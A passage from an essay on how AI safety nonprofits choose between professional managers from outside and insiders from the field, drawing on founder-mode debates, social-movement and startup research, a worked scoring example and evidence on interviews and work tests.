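Many founders have a much lower opinion of professional managers. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, made their case in *Founder Mode* (2024), an essay that spread widely among technology companies. In Graham's account, Brian Chesky of Airbnb followed the usual advice to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs, with disastrous results. Chesky then studied how Steve Jobs ran Apple and took a more direct part in running Airbnb. Other successful founders who heard Chesky speak told Graham that the same had happened to them.

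Graham thinks business schools teach a way of managing suited to people who didn't found the company. A professional manager tells each subordinate what to achieve and leaves the details to them. A founder can talk to people several levels down and step in where something looks wrong. Graham argues that founders who give this up often find they have handed the company to "professional fakers", executives who are better at impressing their superiors than at managing.

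Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the online bank Monzo, largely agrees. In *What Is Founder Mode*, he recommends promoting leaders from within, since they have earned trust over several years and know the business well. He considers ordinary interviews almost useless for judging outside executives because they have been through so many. But he also thinks founders should leave a proven leader alone, because constant interference wastes everybody's time.

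Graham's evidence comes from founders who succeeded. His audience didn't include founders who ignored the same advice and ruined their companies, or those whose companies were rescued by the professional managers who replaced them. The same problem affects comparisons of large companies. Finance researcher Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that shares in founder-led companies outperformed others by nearly 11% between 1993 and 2002, and by more than 4% after he controlled for size, age and industry, according to The Scientist's *The Founder Effect*. But a founder who still runs a company after its IPO has usually kept the job through years when investors could have replaced a weaker founder.

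Ewens and Marx examined companies that might replace a founder, while Graham describes founders who stay and have to decide how much to delegate, so neither refutes the other. A nonprofit hiring its first chief operating officer is in the position Graham describes. Its chief executive usually stays and must supervise someone who knows more about operations.

Following an expert blindly can be as harmful as having none. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of the computer company Oxide, reads the essay on founder mode as describing one mistake, in which founders defer too much to expertise or convention (*Reflections on Founder Mode*). Effective Ventures had a similar problem when its managers couldn't judge their lawyers' advice. A chief executive can address this by asking experts for their reasons and checking some of their work, without rejecting experienced candidates.

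Graham concedes that nobody can run a company of 2,000 people the way they ran one of 20, and that nobody yet understands the alternative very well. He also predicts that founders who can't delegate will use the idea as an excuse. That excuse would be especially tempting in a nonprofit of 15, where a founder can still check everything and may not notice that colleagues are waiting for answers.

### Professional leaders in the pro-choice movement

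Campaign groups are more like safety nonprofits than startups are, because they depend on donations and can't measure their success by a share price. In *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement*, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg (1988) traced the histories of 13 American organizations that campaigned for access to legal abortion.

Staggenborg found that volunteers and other non-professional leaders started the movement and introduced most of its new tactics. Professional leaders typically came later, when organizations had the money to pay them. They set up formal procedures, divided the work more clearly and looked for steady sources of income.

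The formal organizations were more stable and could keep working when public interest fell, as it did among many supporters after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. They could also work in coalitions more easily, because paid staff could attend daytime meetings and stay in touch with other groups, while volunteers had to fit this around jobs and families. But the formal organizations kept mostly to established methods such as lobbying. The informal groups were freer to try disruptive protests and other new tactics, though they often had trouble surviving.

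Some of this might have happened without professional leaders. After 1973 the main fights moved to legislatures and courts, so lobbying would have become more attractive whoever was in charge. Organizations with steady incomes could also afford professionals more easily, so some of their stability may have come before they hired any. Staggenborg's histories show the order of events, but 13 organizations are too few to separate these causes.

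Staggenborg's professional leaders earned their living from the movement and saw it as a career, but they needn't have worked outside it. Her definition would include a student activist who became a career campaign director, but not a retired hospital executive who volunteered. In AI safety, somebody who has spent eight years on the staff of EA organizations is already a professional in this sense. Her findings therefore provide little evidence about hiring outsiders, but they suggest that an organization run by career insiders can also become cautious about tactics.

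Research fellowships and grantmakers benefit greatly from stability and good relations with other groups, and they don't need to invent new forms of protest. A group that organizes demonstrations against AI companies risks more by hiring professional managers. It might hire a professional to handle its accounts and permits but leave the choice of tactics to the activists.

There seems to be no good study comparing the results over time of charity executives recruited from business with those of executives who came up through charities. Such a study would match the choice that safety nonprofits face more closely than any of the research on startups does.

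### Whether size or stage explains the results

Hiring an outside chief executive made no clear difference to the Stanford firms, which seems to contradict Ewens and Marx. But the Stanford result is a simple comparison, which could make outside chief executives look worse than they are. Firms that hired an outside chief executive and kept their employment model went public at a rate about 58% higher than firms that changed neither, though with so few firms, that difference could easily be chance.

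One possible way to reconcile these findings is that organizations need committed insiders when they are small and professional managers as they grow. The organizations Staggenborg studied mostly followed this order. Hannan told Rigoglioso that formal models work better as a company gets larger, but that changing to one from the star or commitment model is dangerous. On this view, the founders' model eventually stops working, and the organization has to take the risk of replacing it.

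Early staff can be very hard to replace. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied the premature deaths of employees who had joined American startups in their first year, and found that losing one greatly reduced the firm's later size. That supports keeping insiders when an organization is young. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, found that a founder's departure had a stronger effect on employee retention in older and larger startups, and among people who had worked with the founder for longer. So growth increases both the need for professional management and the disruption a change of leader can cause.

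How well an organization is doing may matter as much as its size. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish startups. They argue that firms replace founders whose ability doesn't match the quality of the business. This happens in the worst firms, whose founders could do better elsewhere, and in the best, which have outgrown their founders. As this theory predicts, firms that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

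Headcount is a poor guide to when a safety nonprofit should hire a professional manager. An organization of 12 that has just received a grant three times its usual budget may need one immediately, because its founder has never managed that much money. Another with 40 staff and a capable director may need only a better finance lead. The warning signs are late budgets, decisions that wait weeks for the founder, and good staff who leave because nobody manages them.

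In Bidwell's study, bankers hired from outside needed about two years to catch up with colleagues promoted from within, so a nonprofit that waits for these signs may be hiring too late. It could bring in an experienced deputy before it grows, while the founder still has time to explain why the organization works as it does. The deputy could start by changing the accounts and contracts, and change how staff work together only after understanding it.

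## Choosing by role and testing candidates

People who disagree about whether to hire insiders or outsiders often agree about particular jobs. Few would reject a good accountant for having no opinion on how AI might cause a catastrophe, or let someone new to the field choose its research priorities. An obvious compromise is to decide job by job, but the employer then has to work out what each job needs and which candidates have it.

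### Hard and soft operations

Kairos and Constellation, the organizers of the 2026 training programme for generalists, divide operations into "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops are specialist functions with established professional practice, such as finance, law and human resources. The organizers would usually leave these to professionals new to AI safety. Soft ops include programme management, talent management and generalist jobs. For these, they care less about specialist training than about general competence, commitment and a detailed understanding of AI safety, because the manager has to spot valuable opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

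A single job often combines hard operations, such as writing employment contracts, with other work, such as deciding whom to employ. 80,000 Hours thinks the person who leads recruitment needs to know the organization's priorities especially well to notice when an otherwise promising candidate would be a poor fit. One critic of the field's vocabulary objected that programme management and communications are also specialisms. An employer who calls them "generalist" work may overlook the value of fifteen years' experience in them.

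Zachary Robinson of Effective Ventures suggests placing jobs on a scale by asking how far an organization's way of doing something should differ from the usual way, and how much a person needs to know about the movement to make the right trade-offs. Accounting is at one end, because standard methods suit most nonprofits and even a very clever generalist can't match years of training. Research on which causes to fund is at the other. When Robinson worked at Open Philanthropy, its researchers compared causes using values that an ordinary foundation might not share, such as giving equal weight to people wherever they live.

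Robinson places law between the two, because it requires real expertise but legal advice also affects what an organization can say and do. He would hire an in-house lawyer with broad legal knowledge and enough commitment to the mission to translate between outside lawyers and the organization's leaders. The outside lawyers could then be chosen for their greater expertise, even if they care less about the mission. Effective Ventures had no one to do this when its outside lawyers advised silence about FTX.

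### How much of the job is judgement

An illustrative calculation, with invented scores, shows how the choice can depend on the job. Suppose the work consists of execution, such as managing staff and budgets, and field judgement, such as deciding which workshops are worth funding. An outsider scores 10 out of 10 on execution and 4 on judgement. An insider scores 6 and 8. Let *w* be the share of the job's value that depends on judgement. The outsider's overall score is

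10(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 10 − 6*w*

and the insider's is

6(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 6 + 2*w*

The outsider is the better hire when judgement makes up less than 50% of the job. If training raises the outsider's judgement from 4 to 7, their score becomes 10 − 3*w*, where *w* is judgement's share of the job, and the threshold rises to 80%.

| Job | Share that is judgement | Outsider before training | Insider | Outsider after training |
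|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lead | 10% | 9.4 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Programme manager who runs a fellowship others designed | 30% | 8.2 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Chief of staff | 60% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Programme manager who decides what the fellowship is for | 90% | 4.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 |

With these numbers, the outsider is the better finance lead with or without training. The choice of chief of staff depends entirely on whether the outsider can learn the field. "Programme manager" covers two very different jobs, so an employer can't choose by title alone.

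The shares should reflect the stakes of each kind of work rather than the hours it takes. A chief of staff may spend four days a week on meetings and email and one on strategy, but a mistake in strategy could waste a year's work. An employer could list the decisions the new manager will probably make in the next twelve months, mark those that depend on views about AI, and estimate how much harm a mistake in each would do.

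People disagree about whether newcomers need weeks or months to learn the field, but the difference has a fairly small effect on the threshold. Suppose the manager stays for three years and the outsider's judgement remains at 4 until the training is complete. The threshold is about 79% if training takes three weeks and 73% if it takes six months. It falls to 62% if half of outsiders never learn the field and the employer can't tell in advance which ones. An employer should therefore worry more about whether a candidate can learn the field than about how quickly.

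Insiders can learn too, so comparing one candidate after a year of training with the other as they are today is unfair. If a good coach raises the insider's execution from 6 to 8, the trained outsider is better only when judgement makes up less than 67% of the job.

The calculation also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in the other, which isn't always realistic. Understanding AI strategy doesn't make up for a finance lead's failure to pay the organization's taxes. For jobs like this, an employer should set a minimum standard for each skill before adding up scores.

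### When the job or the person changes

Choosing by role is hardest in small organizations, where one job often combines different kinds of work and changes quickly. Forethought, a research nonprofit with 15 staff, advertised for the second member of its operations team in *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026). The job included finance, HR, office management, IT, compliance and events. Most of this is hard operations today, but next year the same person might be choosing whom to invite to a conference.

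Some mixed jobs are also badly designed. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up to the 2026 interview study, reports 25 more interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Five people from other sectors described advertisements that seemed to combine whatever tasks nobody in the organization was doing. An employer advertising such a job may think good candidates are scarce, when few people anywhere could do all the tasks well. Two separate jobs might be easier to fill.

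Another objection concerns promotion. An accountant who does excellent work for two years may reasonably hope to become chief operating officer, a job that includes strategy, and refusing them could create tension in the team. The former leader of a small AI safety group who raised this problem also said it could affect the rest of the field, because another AI safety organization may see the accountant's experience on their CV and hire them for a strategic job they can't do.

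Senior managers may expect a say in strategy from the start. One candidate, who had led teams of more than 20 people, said that when they talked to EA organizations about senior operations jobs, a hiring manager more or less ruled out any part in the biggest strategic decisions because they weren't technical. The candidate thought this was unfair, because the organization's failure would also damage their own reputation. Someone who helps hire for such jobs replied that people who don't know the field often have strong opinions that make little sense with more context. This person would be wary of a senior outsider who wanted a lot of influence over strategy, unless the outsider could accept that the leaders would often overrule them.

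An outsider and an employer can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing before the job starts which decisions the outsider will make, which they will advise on, and what they must learn to take on more. That won't help if the employer privately intends never to promote the outsider.

Larger organizations can keep jobs specialized and still offer promotion, for example from finance officer to head of finance and then chief financial officer. A nonprofit of 12 people can't offer that, but it can buy part-time expertise. A finance director who works there one day a week and for other clients the rest of the time probably doesn't expect to become its chief executive. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes an idea for a service that would connect skilled freelancers with safety organizations. One EA Forum commenter wondered whether small organizations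 that accept specialist help early are more likely to become stable and grow. That is plausible, but the reason may be that well-run organizations are more likely to seek help.

Part-time experts work best on tasks that somebody can define in advance. They don't solve the promotion problem for programme managers, whose work the organization needs every day.

### How well selection methods work

An employer who knows what a job needs still has to find out who can do it. For many years, employers relied on a 1998 summary of how well different selection methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of its figures were too high.

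The problem came from a statistical adjustment. Employees hired for their high test scores have fairly similar scores, so the correlation between score and performance among them understates how well the test would predict performance in a wider group of applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants and followed those who were hired. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whose employers had mostly chosen them in other ways. These employees' scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the adjustment was far too large.

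*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the old and new estimates together.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the better scorer of two performs better | Level that 90% of true correlations should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% | .18 |
| Test of job knowledge | .48 | .40 | 63% | .23 |
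| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61% | .21 |
| Test of general mental ability | .51 | .31 | 60% | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 52% | −.07 |

The percentages are based on the 2022 estimates and the assumption that scores and performance follow a bell curve. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers by the same standards. People in AI safety call a work sample a work test.

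Methods that test skills for the particular job did best. So an employer hiring a programme manager should learn more by asking how the candidate rescued a failing programme than by asking whether they are organized. No single method is very accurate, but combining several improves accuracy. Sackett and colleagues averaged the results of every combination of five common methods, including each method alone, and got .47, compared with .51 using the older figures.

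The results behind these averages vary a good deal (last column). Some structured interviews predict much less than a typical work test does, probably because employers ask about the wrong things. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the new estimates, argues that a method's success depends on how well the quality it tests matches the outcome the employer wants to predict. An interview about AI timelines, for example, tests very different qualities from one about managing a budget.

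Sackett and colleagues also warn that tests of job knowledge generally don't suit jobs that people learn after they start. If an employer plans to teach its new finance director about AI risk, a quiz on the subject during hiring will mostly identify candidates who have already read about it. The employer would learn more by testing whether candidates can understand and use an unfamiliar argument.

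The estimates cover many occupations, so they may not be accurate for a chief operating officer at a 15-person nonprofit. But they are far better evidence than a manager's memory of a few successful hires.

### Work tests and trials in AI safety

Safety organizations already rely heavily on work tests for operations jobs, with good reason. One organization interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. A candidate with a less relevant background did very well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgement. This is only one employer's experience, but it agrees with the research on years of experience. Work tests also help outsiders whose job titles mean little to people in the field.

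AI tools have increased the need for such tests. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement suspiciously well, some from applicants who couldn't discuss their supposed experience on a call. Applicants can also use AI on written exercises done at home. A live exercise is harder to fake, particularly if the interviewer changes the facts halfway through.

A work test is only useful if it resembles the job. One employer tested candidates on different skills from those the job description focused on. Some interviewers also had too little experience of operations or communications to judge the answers. An organization without a finance specialist should probably pay one to write and mark the test for its first finance lead.

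Tests also take time. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another completed weeks of tests, but the final interviewer hadn't seen the work. Trials that last several days and require travel are especially hard for people who have jobs, children or visa problems. Employers may therefore lose the experienced outsiders they hoped to attract, while young insiders who live nearby stay in the process.

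Suppose 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job. That is 2,000 hours of work, nearly all of it by people who won't be hired. The employer could instead ask everyone for a CV and two short answers, give 30 people a one-hour exercise, and pay the best four to do a longer one. That takes about 30 hours of exercises before the paid stage. A short first stage will miss some good people, so the employer should look for evidence of similar work rather than familiar employers. In the 2026 study, the interviewee with the most hiring experience would look for nonprofit experience in operations candidates. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to test, but not whom to hire.

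### Michelle Hutchinson's hiring practices

Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired people and made grants in the EA movement for more than ten years, writes in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025) that she uses work tests even for jobs that depend on soft skills. Candidates for career adviser roles at 80,000 Hours, for instance, took a test of about two hours and spent most of it on a call with a staff member, discussing people they might advise. To assess a therapist for a grant, she talked through how the therapist would handle several typical problems. She thinks employers use such tests too little because they take a lot of work to prepare.

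More controversially, Hutchinson defends unstructured interviews. Interviewers may have different doubts about each candidate, and if they follow a fixed list of questions, they can't explore a weakness that appears halfway through. She compares a good interview to a university admissions interview in philosophy, where the interviewer keeps probing the candidate's argument to see how they think.

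Several commenters replied that a structured interview can include follow-up questions, provided that the interviewer still learns the same things about everyone. One found structured interviews boring, but said that their most successful hires had almost always come from a well-designed process, and that departing from it had worked only with people they already knew well from working together. Research also finds that structured interviews predict performance much better on average than unstructured ones. A sensible compromise is to cover the same qualities with everyone, ask whatever follow-up questions seem useful, and score each quality separately.

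Hutchinson also likes informal references, ideally from someone who has worked with both her and the applicant, since she knows how generous that person's praise tends to be. She will listen to people with a conflict of interest, because those who know a candidate best often like them, but she discounts what they say. References from shared colleagues can be very informative, but outsiders probably have no such colleagues, so an employer who relies on these references will be surer about insiders even when the outsiders are equally good. Commenters raised other problems, such as a candidate's current boss learning about the application, or a legal agreement that prevents a former employer from criticizing the candidate. One commenter usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's permission first.

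Hutchinson scores candidates on different qualities but treats the totals as a guide, because she doubts that any formula captures everything she wants.

### Testing each quality separately

A candidate who talks fluently about AI safety can seem committed, knowledgeable and competent after a single conversation. A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism advises hiring managers to start with the job's main responsibilities, list the skills that predict success at them and, as far as possible, judge candidates only on those skills. Testing the skills in separate exercises makes this easier.

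| Quality | A useful test | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Repair a late project plan, then explain what to cut when the budget falls | Impressive job titles |
| Specialist knowledge | Find the errors in a set of accounts, with an outside accountant marking the answers | General intelligence |
| Commitment | Explain why the work matters and what they would give up to do it | Conference attendance |
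| Ability to learn context | Read ten pages on a dispute in the field and apply them to a real decision | Knowing the field's vocabulary |
| Ease with working norms | Revise a draft after blunt written comments | Shared hobbies |

Different people should score different exercises before they discuss the candidates, so that impressive talk about AI doesn't raise a candidate's bookkeeping score. Nobody has tested this set of exercises in safety organizations, although it follows the general finding that employers should test candidates on samples of the actual work.

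Commitment is the hardest of these qualities to test, since candidates know what the employer hopes to hear. The safety organizations that BlueDot asked look for career choices that match a candidate's stated concern, but a newcomer may not have had a chance to make such choices. An employer could instead describe a realistic conflict, such as a popular programme that no longer seems to reduce risk, and ask what the candidate would recommend to the board. Former colleagues can then say whether the candidate has ever given up something after building it.

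Ben West, who was hiring generalists in 2026, advised candidates to demonstrate success in the kind of work they want to do, which usually isn't public writing. He conceded that this is particularly hard for generalists. A paid trial would let an outsider do so without first volunteering for a year.

### Combining the two kinds of person

One way an organization can also try to get both professional experience and knowledge of the field is direct search, in which a recruiter approaches suitable people instead of waiting for them to apply. This suits senior managers, who may never see a post on a specialist job board. The employer could ask people who run hospitals, startups or mainstream charities to name the best manager they have worked with, then invite that person to talk.

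Good recruiters are also scarce. In *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (2025), Abraham Rowe reports that organizations can't find or keep the recruiters they want. Some organizations may be able to use outside recruiters. Impact Ops' *Senior Recruitment Specialist, AI Safety* advertises for a recruiter with at least five years' experience, a record of managing clients and genuine interest in AI safety. There is little data on the outcomes of searches. 80,000 Hours found that searches reach people missing from its database, but hasn't shown that those people perform better than other hires. At the bank Bidwell studied, hires from headhunters did worse than people whom employees had recommended.

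Structured onboarding is another option. A new operations director might spend the first month reading about the organization's main strategic disagreements, meeting the people who hold each view and attending a conference. They could also work through several of last year's decisions and compare their answers with what the leaders did. A mentor would correct mistakes before the director had to make such decisions alone. 80,000 Hours reports that some organizations use reading groups, conferences and mentoring in this way, but gives no results. Kairos and Constellation began a training programme in June 2026 that combined early weeks of meeting people and refining project ideas with about three months of practical work. Its organizers hoped to place most participants who wanted jobs within a year of finishing, so it is too early to judge.

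An employer could also pair an experienced outsider with a junior colleague who knows the field. Suppose a nonprofit hires Maria, the hospital training manager who had never heard of "takeoff speed", to run its fellowship. Her associate has spent three years in AI safety. Maria sets the schedule, manages the staff and teaches the associate to run a budget. The associate explains why two research groups disagree and warns her when an applicant's project repeats old work.

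In the earlier example, an outsider who could fully use a colleague's judgement would score 10 on execution and 8 on judgement, and would beat the insider in every job. In practice, Maria may ignore the associate's advice, or the associate may be too nervous to contradict her. If the associate is the only person who understands the field, Maria may become a manager in name only. The director could settle their disagreements for the first few months and let Maria decide more as she learns.

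Unlike BancoSol's bankers and social workers, the two people do different work, so they have less reason to clash. Pairing also prepares the associate for promotion. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job". But no safety organization seems to have published results from such pairs, and a nonprofit that can afford only one salary will still have to choose between the two people.
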